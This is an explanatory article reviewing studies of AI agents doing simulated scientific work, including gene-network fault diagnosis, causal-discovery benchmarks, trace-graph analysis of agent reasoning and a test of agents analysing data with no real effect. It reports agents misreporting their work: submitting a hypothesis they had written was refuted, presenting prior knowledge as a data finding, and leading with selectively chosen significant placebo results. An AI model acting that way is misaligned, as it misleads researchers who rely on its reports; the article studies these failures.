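A wrong diagnosis can lead to a successful repair because each trait depends on several genes. In one session on an easy organism, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked genes in groups of five to narrow down the fault, then tested single genes. After 21 experiments it concluded that G012 was stuck high. It then blocked G012, and every trait returned to normal. The actual fault was that G018 was stuck low, and blocking G012 happened to compensate for it. On Mayo's account, the repair was a weak test of the diagnosis, because it could easily have succeeded even if the diagnosis was false.

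The team's original scoring program contained a mistake that a control would have caught. It divided the number of healthy traits by the total number of traits, so an agent that did nothing to an organism with one abnormal trait out of three scored 2/3. After a reviewer of the paper noticed the error, Gogleva and colleagues corrected the program, recalculated every repair score and added a control in which nobody intervenes. The control scores 0.15 instead of zero because in three of the 20 organisms the abnormal trait is so close to the healthy range that noise can move it inside. The correction lowered the weakest agents' scores most, and the corrected scores show that GPT-4o did no better than the control. The diagnosis scores did not depend on the faulty calculation. According to a note on the LUCA paper, later fixes to the simulator affect some of the paper's other results.

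### Too few experiments, or the wrong ones?

Running too few experiments does not seem to explain the wrong diagnoses. Models that experimented more did tend to diagnose better, with Claude Opus 4.6 averaging 24.1 experiments per session and GPT-4o 7.4. But these models differ in many other ways, so Gogleva and colleagues compared each model's longer sessions with its own shorter ones. The diagnosis was correct in 26% of the longer sessions and 29% of the shorter ones. Testing a larger share of the genes also made almost no difference within a model.

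This comparison controls for differences between models but not between organisms. An agent may run more experiments because an organism is confusing, which could hide a benefit of experimenting more.

The available experiments could identify the fault in all but seven of the 60 organisms. To check this, the team simulated every possible fault in each organism and looked for rivals, meaning faults that would produce nearly the same abnormal traits as the true one. Fourteen organisms had no rivals. In another 39, the available experiments could distinguish every rival from the true fault. The remaining seven each had a rival that no available experiment could rule out.

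Agents diagnosed 31% of the organisms without rivals and 30% of those with distinguishable rivals, so having no rivals did not help. This is less surprising given that "identifiable" here means identifiable to someone who knows the organism's wiring, as the researchers did. The agent has to infer the wiring from at most 31 experiments, and several networks could fit the same results. For the 53 organisms, the experiments could in principle have revealed the fault, but we don't know how often a very good scientist with the same budget would have found it.

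The third explanation is that agents chose uninformative experiments. An experiment counted as discriminating if the true fault and a rival predicted values more than 0.10 apart for at least one trait. In the 43 organisms where some experiment could discriminate between the true fault and at least one rival, 24.1% of the agents' experiments were discriminating, compared with 19.2% of experiments chosen at random. The difference is too consistent across organisms to be luck, but it is small. Like the models that mostly ran positive tests in the number games, these agents did not seem to look for experiments for which their hypotheses predicted different results.

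Even so, in 91% of the sessions on these organisms, the agent ran at least one discriminating experiment before its diagnosis. This required little skill, because if each random experiment has a 19.2% chance of discriminating, ten of them will include a discriminating one about 88% of the time. More importantly, only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct. The agent usually had the evidence early and ran a median of 16 more experiments after getting it. In 97% of those sessions, at least one discriminating result came from changing a single gene or signal.

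A single discriminating result may not settle the diagnosis, because it can rule out one rival diagnosis and leave another. Organisms with any rival diagnoses had 2.3 on average. In 24 of the 39 organisms with distinguishable rivals, one well-chosen experiment would have ruled out all of them, but the other 15 required several. So the 91% is the share of agents that had some relevant evidence, and many of them may not have had enough.

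Faults in signals are a simpler case. A signal that is always on can produce the same pattern as a stuck gene. To distinguish the two, the agent can switch the suspected signal on. If the traits do not change, the signal was probably on already. Eight organisms had this kind of fault. The agent ran this experiment before diagnosing in 36 of the 56 sessions on these organisms. Only one of the 56 earned any credit, for a diagnosis in which GPT-4o named the right signal but the wrong type of fault. Interpreting this experiment takes little knowledge of the wiring, so not knowing the wiring is less of an excuse for the agents' failure here.

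### The agent that tested G008 three times

One agent suspected a fault in gene G008 and tested for it in experiments 5, 6 and 7, changing the gene in a different way each time. All three results were closer to what the true fault would produce than to what a fault in G008 would produce. The agent ran 14 more experiments, then diagnosed G008 anyway, and its repair worked.

This is a weaker case of an agent ignoring a refutation than it appears. The two predictions for each experiment came from the simulator, and the agent never saw them. By the researchers' criterion of a difference greater than 0.10, none of the single-gene experiments that the agent ran before its diagnosis separated G008 from the true fault. The results favoured the true fault but were not decisive. The decisive result came in experiment 22, just after the agent had committed to its diagnosis and could no longer change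 it. One trait was 0.60, but it should have been about 0.79 if G008 had been at fault.

To see that the first three results counted against a fault in G008, the agent would have had to work out what result such a fault would produce in each experiment. The researchers therefore tested whether models can do this.

### The probes

The team put a series of questions, which they call probes, to the same seven models. The models had to do little of the work themselves in the early probes and more of it in the later ones.

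In Probe 1, the models read about one experiment and two possible faults. They were told what trait value to expect under each fault and what value was observed, and had to say which fault the result supported. On 69 results that distinguished between the two faults, six models were right every time and DeepSeek V3.1 was right 97% of the time. In Probe 2, the models were also told that one of the two faults was their current hypothesis and asked whether to keep or change it. They almost always gave up a hypothesis that the result contradicted. Only DeepSeek V3.1 often gave up a hypothesis that the result supported, keeping it 74% of the time.

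Models did much worse when the correct answer was that the result could not distinguish between the two faults. In 43 questions, the predictions for the two faults differed by at most 0.03, and the question included a warning that deviations of about 0.05 were common. In probe 1, the models could answer "undetermined" but did so only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked the fault whose prediction was closer to the result. In probe 2, they abandoned their hypothesis because of such a result in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases.

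The closer prediction does gain a little support. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the reading matches one prediction exactly and is 0.03 from the other, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which raises a probability of 50% to about 54%. The models' mistake was to treat such weak evidence as conclusive. An agent that draws a conclusion from every result can change its mind often without learning anything.

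Probe 3 used whole experimental records. For each of the 43 organisms with a distinguishable rival, the team cut off a real session just before the diagnosis. The records had a median of 22 experiments, and nearly all came from Claude Opus 4.6. In version 3a, the model received the record, two possible faults and the values predicted under each fault for every experiment. In version 3b, it received the record and the two faults without the predictions. In version 3c, it received only the record and had to name the fault. The last column shows how often each model had found the fault in its own live sessions on the same organisms.

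| Model | 3a: predictions supplied | 3b: predictions withheld | 3c: no candidates named | Own live sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

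When the models were given the predictions, their accuracy was between 0.88 and 1.00, so they could find the relevant results in a long record. Without the predictions, it fell to between 0.51 and 0.74. The models answered "undetermined" only once in 301 tries, so guessing would score about 0.5, and four of the seven did little better than chance. The drop was just as large when the team repeated both versions with records from Qwen 3.5. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to work out what results to expect from each possible fault.

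The drop is convincing, but there are two reasons to be careful about the explanation. First, deriving the predictions requires knowing the wiring, and the study does not establish how well anyone could infer it from 22 experiments, so even a perfect reasoner might score well below 1.00 on version 3b. Second, answers were limited to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which left the models little room for calculation.

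Second, Qwen 3.5 named the right fault 77% of the time when choosing from dozens of possibilities, but only 53% of the time when choosing between two. If comparing predictions were the only way to reach a diagnosis, choosing between two should be easier. Qwen may have used a shortcut, such as looking for a gene that responds to a change in one direction but not the other.

The table also suggests that the first explanation, that agents experiment badly, is partly right. GPT-4o found the fault in 9% of its own sessions and in 37% of the records that came mostly from Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 12% and 42%. Much of both models' failure therefore came from the evidence they had collected. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58% both times, as expected, since most of the records were its own.

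### Testing the true cause in both directions

Successful sessions had one thing in common. The agent had usually pushed the faulty gene both up and down before making its diagnosis.

| How the agent tested the true cause | Sessions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| never | 108 | 0% |
| in one direction | 156 | 4% |
| in both directions | 156 | 71% |

The same order held for each of the seven models, although some of the groups were small. Such a pair of experiments should help because boosting a gene that is stuck at its maximum should change little, while blocking it should change the traits. An agent can notice this contrast without knowing how the rest of the organism works.

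But this is only an association, and causation may run the other way. An agent that already suspects the right gene will probably test it more thoroughly. Claude Opus 4.6 tested only about a fifth of its targets in both directions, but it did so for the right gene in 38 of its 60 sessions. Something had probably drawn its attention to that gene before it ran the second test.

Agents can switch signals on but not off, so they could never test faulty signals in both directions, and they never fully diagnosed one. Leaving out the sessions with these faults raises the success rate after one-directional tests from 4% to about 6%, so they explain very little of the difference between one-directional and two-directional testing. To find out whether two-directional testing causes better diagnoses, researchers would have to require it in some randomly chosen sessions and compare the results with the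 other sessions.

### Prediction without explanation in other simulated worlds

Three other benchmarks separate getting a good result from understanding the system behind it. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated laboratory with crystals. Hidden equations determine how a crystal's properties, such as temperature and radiation, affect one another and its frequency. The agent studies earlier measurements, runs experiments on one crystal, and then predicts the frequency of another. At each step, it also has to write down which properties it thinks affect which others.

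GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, predicted 92% of the frequencies correctly in systems of six variables when it could only read measurements. However, its map of causes scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means that every arrow is right and none is missing. When it could also experiment, it predicted 80% correctly and its map scored 0.80. Predicting the frequency requires only the equation for the frequency, which an agent can get right while being wrong about how the other properties affect one another, so a correct prediction barely tests the rest of the map.

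Agents in CausaLab also stopped early. They left about half of their experiments unused, and in failed runs their final hypothesis often contradicted measurements they had already made. When Yang and colleagues added a step in which the agent checked its hypothesis against its data before answering, accuracy in the four-variable systems rose from 48% to 60%. That is 30 correct answers out of 50 instead of 24, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, the failed runs suggest, as do the results with invented organisms, that agents do not compare what their hypothesis implies with what they have seen.

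In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents design drones and learn about damage only from the drones that return. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna makes a drone easier for the enemy to detect, so most of the survivors have broken antennas. An agent that sees this may decide to strengthen the antenna, which makes detection more likely. Each agent can test up to 200 drones in ten batches before it submits a final design and a short report explaining it.

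The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved 68% survival, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85% depending on the scenario. Simple strategies without a language model, such as giving every component the same high protection, reached 49% to 53%. In about a tenth of the antenna sessions, the agent found a good antenna setting but then submitted a bad one. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival with the antenna's protection at 5, then ended with it at 10. More reasoning did not clearly help, since GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its normal reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest.

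Only 5% to 7% of the sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. This figure is less reliable than the survival rates because language models graded the reports and agreed with one another only moderately on this part. The graders also looked for chains of causes and testable predictions, which an agent might leave out of a short report even if it had understood the mechanism. At first, a leak in the game's software showed some agents the name of the hidden scenario, which raised survival in those trials by an average of 18.5 points. The team closed the leak before collecting its main results.

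An older benchmark measures the choice of experiments more directly. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, built ten simulated worlds, including the spread of a disease and the growth of animal populations. They scored each experiment by its expected information gain, which is the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about the hidden quantities:

expected information gain = uncertainty before the experiment − average uncertainty after it

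An experiment provides almost no information if the plausible hypotheses predict the same result. The benchmark compares each experiment the agent chooses with the best of 100 random ones. Of six models, GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments, but models that made good predictions did not always choose informative experiments. Telling the models what the data were about often failed to help. In one world, for example, models assumed that a signal faded evenly in all directions and kept assuming so as results came in.

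Gandhi and colleagues also had each agent explain its findings to a second model that had seen no experiments. The second model predicted less accurately than the agent, so the explanations lost some of what the agent had learned. These models are now about two years old, and the benchmark has other weaknesses. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) leaves out two of the ten worlds because a language model plays the human participants in them, so an agent in those worlds is partly discovering another model's preferences.

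### Does the gap persist in newer models?

All seven models in the organism study have newer successors. The organisms are nearly free of noise, so an agent rarely has to repeat an experiment or do statistics, which makes the task easier than real biology. But their wiring is random, so an agent cannot use what is known about real genes, as a biologist would.

The study's simple programs are also weak baselines. They diagnosed no more than 10% of medium organisms, which makes 55% look impressive. On hard organisms, however, CausalSweep scored 0.55 for diagnosis and the best language model only 0.40. None of these programs shows what a method built to infer the wiring and compare every possible fault could achieve with 31 experiments.

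*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. Agents repair failing production systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, by adjusting about 25 controls in up to 15 experiments. Each agent must recommend a repair that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement, and explain the cause of the failure. GPT-6 Astra found a good enough repair in about 53% of the systems, and in 43% it also explained the cause well enough. GPT-6.1 Sol did both in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

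So the gap persists, although its size varies between models. Across the 12 models tested, only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct explanation. The gap was about 10 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 22 for Claude Opus 5.5. ACED requires a different kind of explanation than the organism tasks do, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the gap has narrowed since Claude Opus 4.6.

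ACED also includes a stronger simple method, which ranks the controls by how closely they correlate with the output, tests them in that order and keeps what works. It repaired about 51% of the systems, nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra, but could not explain the causes well. Repairing a system is therefore poor evidence of understanding in ACED too.

The GPT-6 models were much better at choosing what to test. They tested the right controls in the helpful direction in about 90% of their sessions, but only about half included a repair that worked. Most of the other sessions lacked the right dose or a second control. Limited memory was part of the problem, because an agent in the standard version sees only its last result and its own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see its full history, the share of systems that it both repaired and explained rose from 41% to 56%.

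*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looks more closely at the step that failed in the probes. Its ten agents planned experiments to identify how a chemical reaction proceeds. The weaker agents could often update their beliefs and tell hypotheses apart, but were less reliable at stating how the hypotheses' predictions would differ. The stronger agents did well at all three. This suggests that better models can learn to derive predictions, at least in chemistry, where they have prior knowledge. Giving version 3b of the probes to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would test whether they can also do this for an organism they have never seen.

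## How agents reason across eight scientific domains

In ordinary chemistry or materials science, unlike with the invented organisms, nobody can calculate what every experiment would show under every hypothesis. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, therefore examined the agents' traces to see whether each hypothesis led to a test and each result led to a conclusion. They concluded that agents can carry out scientific work but do not reason scientifically. The study covers more than 25,000 runs, but this finding is based largely on about 620 traces that a language model labelled, and the labels may not be reliable.

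The agents ran in LamaLab's *Corral*, software that separates the agent from its environment (the task, the tools and the scoring) so that researchers can change the model or the scaffold while keeping everything else the same. The team tested GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple scaffolds. ReAct instructs the model to write down its thoughts before each action. Structured tool calling lets the model use a tool through a standard interface without explaining why.

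### From building surfaces to identifying ions

Four of the eight domains are mostly routine workflows. Agents operate a real atomic force microscope, simulate molecules, build models of catalyst surfaces, and train a machine-learning model to predict a property of materials. In a fifth, they plan how to synthesise a molecule within a budget. In the other three, agents must form and test hypotheses to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, a hidden network of resistors from measurements between its nodes, or the metal ions in a solution.

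In the ion task, the agent can add reagents, filter off solids, measure acidity and hold a sample in a flame. A simulator calculates the resulting colours and solids from thermodynamic data. The easiest level has three to five possible ions with distinct chemistry, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike. The sample is limited, so a wasted experiment leaves less for later tests. The agent gets credit only if its whole list of ions is right.

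The table gives success rates for some of the tasks, with ReAct first and structured tool calling second.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst surface | 100% / 100% | 87% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Property prediction | 73% / 100% | 73% / 53% | 0% / 80% |
| Synthesis plan, easiest level | 85% / 88% | 75% / 85% | 5% / 78% |
| Synthesis plan, hardest level | 38% / 38% | 18% / 12% | 0% / 3% |
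| Resistor network | 73% / 73% | 0% / 0% | 20% / 47% |
| Ions, easiest level | 60% / 56% | 6% / 6% | 16% / 16% |
| Ions, hardest level | 28% / 22% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 2% |
| Structure from spectra, easiest level | 42% / 25% | 2% / 6% | 4% / 6% |

Agents generally did better on workflows than on tasks that require hypotheses, although no agent succeeded at the third of the four microscope levels.

### How a trace becomes a graph

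Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces in two passes. In the first, it marked each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment (an interpretation of evidence) or a commitment (an answer that the agent sticks to without full support). In the second, it drew arrows between the steps, for example from a hypothesis to the test that addresses it, or from a hypothesis to its revised version (an update). Claude had to back every label and arrow with a quotation from the trace.

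In an invented example from the ion task, an agent goes through a complete loop of testing and revising. The agent has added hydrochloric acid to the sample, and a white solid has formed.

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes that the solid is silver chloride. | hypothesis |
| It adds ammonia, which dissolves silver chloride. | test |
| The solid stays white and does not dissolve. | evidence |
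| The agent notes that silver chloride would have dissolved. | judgment |
| It now proposes that the ion is lead. | new hypothesis, with an update arrow from the old one |
| It adds potassium iodide to a fresh portion of the sample. | test |
| A bright yellow solid forms, as lead iodide would. | evidence |
| The agent answers "lead". | final answer |

As an example of an untested claim, suppose a solution is green and the agent writes that it probably contains nickel. The agent uses its remaining experiments on other ions, then includes nickel in its answer. But chromium can also turn a solution green. The agent could have tested for nickel by adding dimethylglyoxime, which forms a red solid with nickel, but it didn't. The graph therefore has no arrow from the nickel hypothesis to a test.

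Some real traces contain plainer failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a structure for one unknown molecule and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. Claude wrote that this ruled out the proposed structure, then submitted that structure anyway, reasoning that simulations can have errors.

### What the rates count

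A program searched the finished graphs for patterns such as a hypothesis without a test. The figures for single models are averages across domains.

| The agent | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left a hypothesis untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| left gathered evidence unused | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| never updated a hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
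| revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the 68% is the share of traces in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. An agent that runs more experiments has more chances to ignore a result. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved the most tasks and tended to make the most tool calls, has the highest rate.

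The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it does not mean that agents ignored three out of four refutations. It is better compared with the share of traces in which the agent left a contradiction unresolved, which was 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude's traces contained a revision after a refutation nearly twice as often as an unresolved contradiction, although one trace can contain both. Similarly, the 71% includes agents whose first hypothesis was correct and needed no update.

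Unused evidence was most common in routine workflows, at 82%, where it may do little harm. Under the labelling instructions, every tool output counts as evidence, even a message confirming that a file has been saved, which an agent has no reason to discuss. Agents often succeeded at these tasks despite leaving evidence unused. In the ion task, however, ignoring a solid that failed to dissolve could lead to the wrong answer, so a single rate for all eight domains combines harmless omissions with serious ones.

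### How reliable are the labels?

Three experts reviewed 25 traces to check the labels. They agreed with one another on 92.6% of the items and with Claude on 95.7%. Because the experts rated nearly every label correct, they would agree on most items by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.067, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team prefers a different correction, which gives 0.853, but that number is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information.

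The check also covers the labels and arrows that Claude produced, but the reported failures depend on missing arrows. Evidence counts as unused if no arrow leads from it to a conclusion, so if Claude overlooked a real connection, the agent appears to have ignored its evidence. Such oversights were more likely because Claude was instructed to leave out an arrow when in doubt. Claude also read each trace in windows of 20 messages, which makes connections between distant steps easier to miss.

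Even a few missing arrows would matter. Suppose that an agent gathers 15 pieces of evidence and uses all of them, and that Claude overlooks 5% of the connections. The chance that at least one piece appears unused is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

Nobody knows the real share of missing arrows, so this calculation does not show that the 68% is wrong. To measure the error, experts would have to draw the arrows themselves before seeing Claude's.

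The paper's appendix also gives conflicting rates of revision after a refutation. Its table lists 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for GPT-4o, but the text that refers to the table gives 4% and 1%. One set must be wrong or out of date.

The label "untested" can be harsh too. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred from a spectrum that a molecule contained an acetyl group and then requested the molecule's mass. The inference counts as an untested claim because the agent did not design an experiment to check for the acetyl group. But a chemist might well ask for the mass next, since it narrows down the possible structures.

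### Is it the model or the scaffold?

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute these failures to the models and argue that better scaffolds alone cannot repair them. Their main statistical evidence is an analysis of what predicts success. They first gave each model multiple-choice questions on every domain, some requiring knowledge and others reasoning, and estimated its two abilities from the answers. They then fitted a formula that is roughly

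log-odds of success = baseline + *a* × knowledge + *b* × reasoning + scaffold + domain and difficulty + individual task.

The weights *a* and *b* could vary with the domain and its difficulty level. Knowledge and reasoning together accounted for about 45% of the explained variation in success, with reasoning ability alone accounting for 41.4%. The domain and difficulty accounted for 33%, the individual task for 21%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

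These shares depend on how much each factor varied in the study. The models ranged from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both scaffolds were minimal loops, so the comparison cannot show how much a very different scaffold would help. With only three models, it is also hard to separate reasoning ability from other differences between them, such as training in tool use.

Averaging also hides large effects of the scaffold. GPT-OSS-120B built every catalyst surface correctly with structured tool calling but none with ReAct, partly because it often made formatting errors, such as leaving out a closing tag that ReAct requires. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with ReAct on the middle level of the ion task, at 46% against 22%. The team compared eight versions of the formula, but none allows a scaffold to help one model more than another, so opposing effects like these can cancel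 out.

The team drew the graphs only for ReAct traces, so they can't be used to compare how agents reason in the two scaffolds. To make that comparison, experts labelled 773 traces by hand from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both scaffolds. Most kinds of behaviour differed more between models than between scaffolds, but there were exceptions. For example, Claude stated a plan 240 times with ReAct and 34 times with structured tool calling.

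Other evidence on whether scaffolding helps is mixed. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) finds that workflows built for AI scientists do not consistently produce better hypotheses than a general agent with the same model. It also finds that agents can do better when given summaries of how results vary between conditions, so part of their difficulty is finding the relevant evidence. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. These findings support the view that simple scaffolding is not enough. However, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and some researchers report that agents test hypotheses better under protocols that make them record and update their beliefs. LamaLab now offers scaffolds for planning and reflection, which the study did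 not include.

### Continuing another agent's run

The team also tested whether agents would do better if they continued from part of a successful run. They chose tasks that agents solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. They gave a new agent either the first one or two steps of an earlier successful run or all but the last one or two, as if it had taken those steps itself. The software repeated the tool calls to put the laboratory in the matching state. As a control, other agents received parts of failed runs. Each condition had 15 attempts per task.

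In routine workflows, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate. In the ion and spectrum tasks, early steps hardly helped, and success jumped only when the agent received nearly the whole run. When the agent received most of a failed run, its success rate fell to 12% or less in the ion and spectrum tasks but stayed at 40% or more in property prediction.

Ríos-García and colleagues take this as further evidence that the problem lies in the model, but an excellent chemist might show some of the same pattern. The first steps of an ion analysis, such as listing the reagents, reveal little about the sample, while a nearly complete record contains most of the answer. An agent that continues a failed run also starts with a partly used sample, so it may fail because it runs out of material as well as because it trusts bad reasoning. The experiment measured success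 rather than the patterns in the graphs, so it does not directly support the paper's claim that those patterns persist when agents receive a nearly complete successful run.

The same experiment measured reliability, as the chance that an agent solves a task in every one of *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, this chance is

P(all *k* attempts succeed) = *p*ᵏ.

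An agent that succeeds half the time has only a 6% chance of succeeding four times in a row, and one that succeeds 90% of the time has a 66% chance. In the domains that require hypotheses, the chance of succeeding on all four attempts, averaged across tasks, was below 10%.

Much of this drop follows from the choice of tasks. If success rates were spread evenly between 20% and 80%, the average chance of four successes in a row would be about 11%. If the team had included tasks that agents always solve, the curve would have fallen more slowly. The result is still a practical warning, because a laboratory cannot count on such an agent to give the same answer twice. But it does not show that bad reasoning caused the inconsistency.

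### Does a trace show what the agent used?

The evidence a model mentions may differ from the evidence it uses. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) notes that it is unclear how written reasoning relates to the computation that produces an answer. In one of the labelled traces, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained a list of 20 possible structures for an unknown molecule, including the correct one. It wrote that it was looking at the list, but then simulated a molecule with two carbon atoms too few to be on the list.

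Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, avoid this problem by changing the data. They gave agents 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, with the evidence for the correct answer intact, removed or reversed. An agent that relies on the data should change its answer or report a problem when the evidence is missing, and give the opposite answer when it is reversed. Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. They answered correctly and responded properly to both changes only 41% of the time.

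In one run, Zhang and Li asked which gene identifies a type of cell after deleting the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as the only remaining option. Keeping a well-established answer when one dataset is incomplete can be reasonable, but the agent should then say that the answer does not come from the data. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could usually read the data, but they often relied on what they already knew about the genes instead.

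This study supports the claim that agents neglect evidence, and its method is more convincing than labelling traces. Zhang and Li also argue that a single trace cannot show whether the evidence determined the answer, because two agents can produce identical traces on the original data and still respond differently when the data change.

### Would human scientists do better?

Ríos-García and colleagues did not label any human traces for comparison. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the study's leaders, told Science News that human scientists revise their ideas as results come in and that AI does not. This may be true, but the study measured only AI, and people do not always revise their ideas either. In Wason's number puzzle, students often kept testing a rule just after he had told them it was wrong. A chemist thinking aloud while identifying ions would probably also leave some observations unmentioned.

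The closest human data come from a pilot study in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025). In it, 18 people solved problems while thinking aloud, and two annotators scored the recordings for 28 elements of reasoning. The problems were general and did not involve laboratory work, so the study provides no human figures to compare with the 68% or the 26%.

### Models of late 2026

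Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the study with models from late 2026. The study did test GPT-OSS-120B, which is a reasoning model, although Science News wrote that agents built on reasoning models had yet to be tested. But 41% of that model's traces contained malformed responses, so its results give little evidence of how stronger reasoning models would do. Later work has mostly taken the finding as a starting point. *EvoSCM* (2026), for example, cites the failure to revise hypotheses as a reason to have agents maintain an explicit model of causes.

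*ChemDeduce* (2026) comes closest to repeating the ion task. Eight frontier models identify unknown substances through simulated experiments, and a language model scores their reasoning regardless of whether the answer is right. Another language model generates the instrument readings, so a wrong reading could mislead a careful agent. Corral instead calculates the results of its ion experiments from thermodynamic data. The *ChemDeduce* scores are also not comparable with the rates from the graphs.

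Newer agents can complete difficult scientific work. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a set of 70 tasks from researchers' own work, GPT-6 Astra solved 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 63.3%, each running in its developer's own scaffold. These scores measure task completion, and the conference paper *Position* describes how such scores can mislead. In 28 attempts, coding agents tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. The main model used incorrect reasoning to reach a result that looked right in 4 of its 20 attempts, and two other frontier models did so in 4 of their 8. That reasoning failed when the conditions of the simulation changed.

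## Data with no effect in it: how often agents report a significant result

When the data contain no effect, every effect an agent reports is false. This makes scoring simpler than labeling the agent's trace, which requires judging whether the agent ignored a piece of evidence. Such data also show whether an agent takes into account how many analyses it tried before it found a significant result.

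Twenty independent tests on data with no effect in it have a 64% chance of giving at least one significant result. The chance is about 26% for 6 tests and 60% for 18. Real outcomes are usually correlated (people with jobs also earn more, for example), which tends to lower these chances. But looking separately at women, parents or the residents of one town adds more tests.

### A job programme that does nothing

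In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an imaginary programme that helps people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, and a random half of them joined the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. That allows 18 simple comparisons, even without subgroups. The equations that generated the outcomes left the programme out, so its true effect on all of them was zero.

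The agents received the data and a codebook with the prescribed statistical method, a regression of one outcome on programme membership. They could choose the outcome, the follow-up time, which participants to include and which background characteristics to adjust for. They were told that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". They were encouraged to explore the data, and were also told to explain their choice and to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding and the alternatives they had considered.

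GPT-6 Luna, the OpenAI model that ran most of the study's experiments, led with a significant result on 97 of 99 datasets. Its program crashed on one other dataset. GPT-6.1 Sol led with a significant result 88% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 54%.

Each chosen analysis was statistically sound on its own. In a related set of simulations, Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's programs on fresh data with no effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as valid tests should. The false positives therefore came from choosing which analysis to report.

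Simulated data might lead agents to report effects that they would not report in real data, so the team repeated the experiment with data from three published studies. One evaluated a workplace wellness programme, and another evaluated a video about long-term finances for mothers who worked in schools. In both, the team shuffled the record of who had received the treatment. The third was a consumer survey, to which they added a made-up treatment that nobody had received. They also removed names, changed dates and renamed variables, and found no sign in the logs that the agents had recognised the studies. Luna reported a significant effect of these placebo treatments in 99 of 102 datasets (97.1%).

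### Rerunning the agent to correct its p-value

When an agent picks the analysis after looking at the data, the ordinary p-value no longer applies, and we need to ask something else. Among all the datasets on which the agent would have picked this analysis, how often would chance make the p-value this small? Nobody can wipe a human analyst's memory and start again with different data, but with an agent this is easy. Gunsilius and colleagues use it to build a replay test:

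1. The agent analyses the full data, reports a p-value and saves a program that repeats only the chosen analysis.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples, for example a tenth of the participants each, and runs the saved program on every one. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is at least as small as the reported one, and otherwise unfavourable.
3. Fresh copies of the agent receive the original request with one subsample each. They do not know what the original agent chose.
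4. After each copy has committed to an analysis, it compares its choice with the original one and states whether the two match.

Let *a*₁ be the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent picks the same analysis again, *a*₀ the share of unfavourable ones, and *p* the reported p-value. The selection multiplier is

λ = *a*₁ / (*p* × *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *a*₀),

and the corrected p-value is *p* × λ. The denominator is the overall chance that the agent picks this analysis when there is no effect, because favourable data then occur with probability *p*. An agent that picks the analysis equally often on both kinds of data has a multiplier of 1, and its p-value stays as it is.

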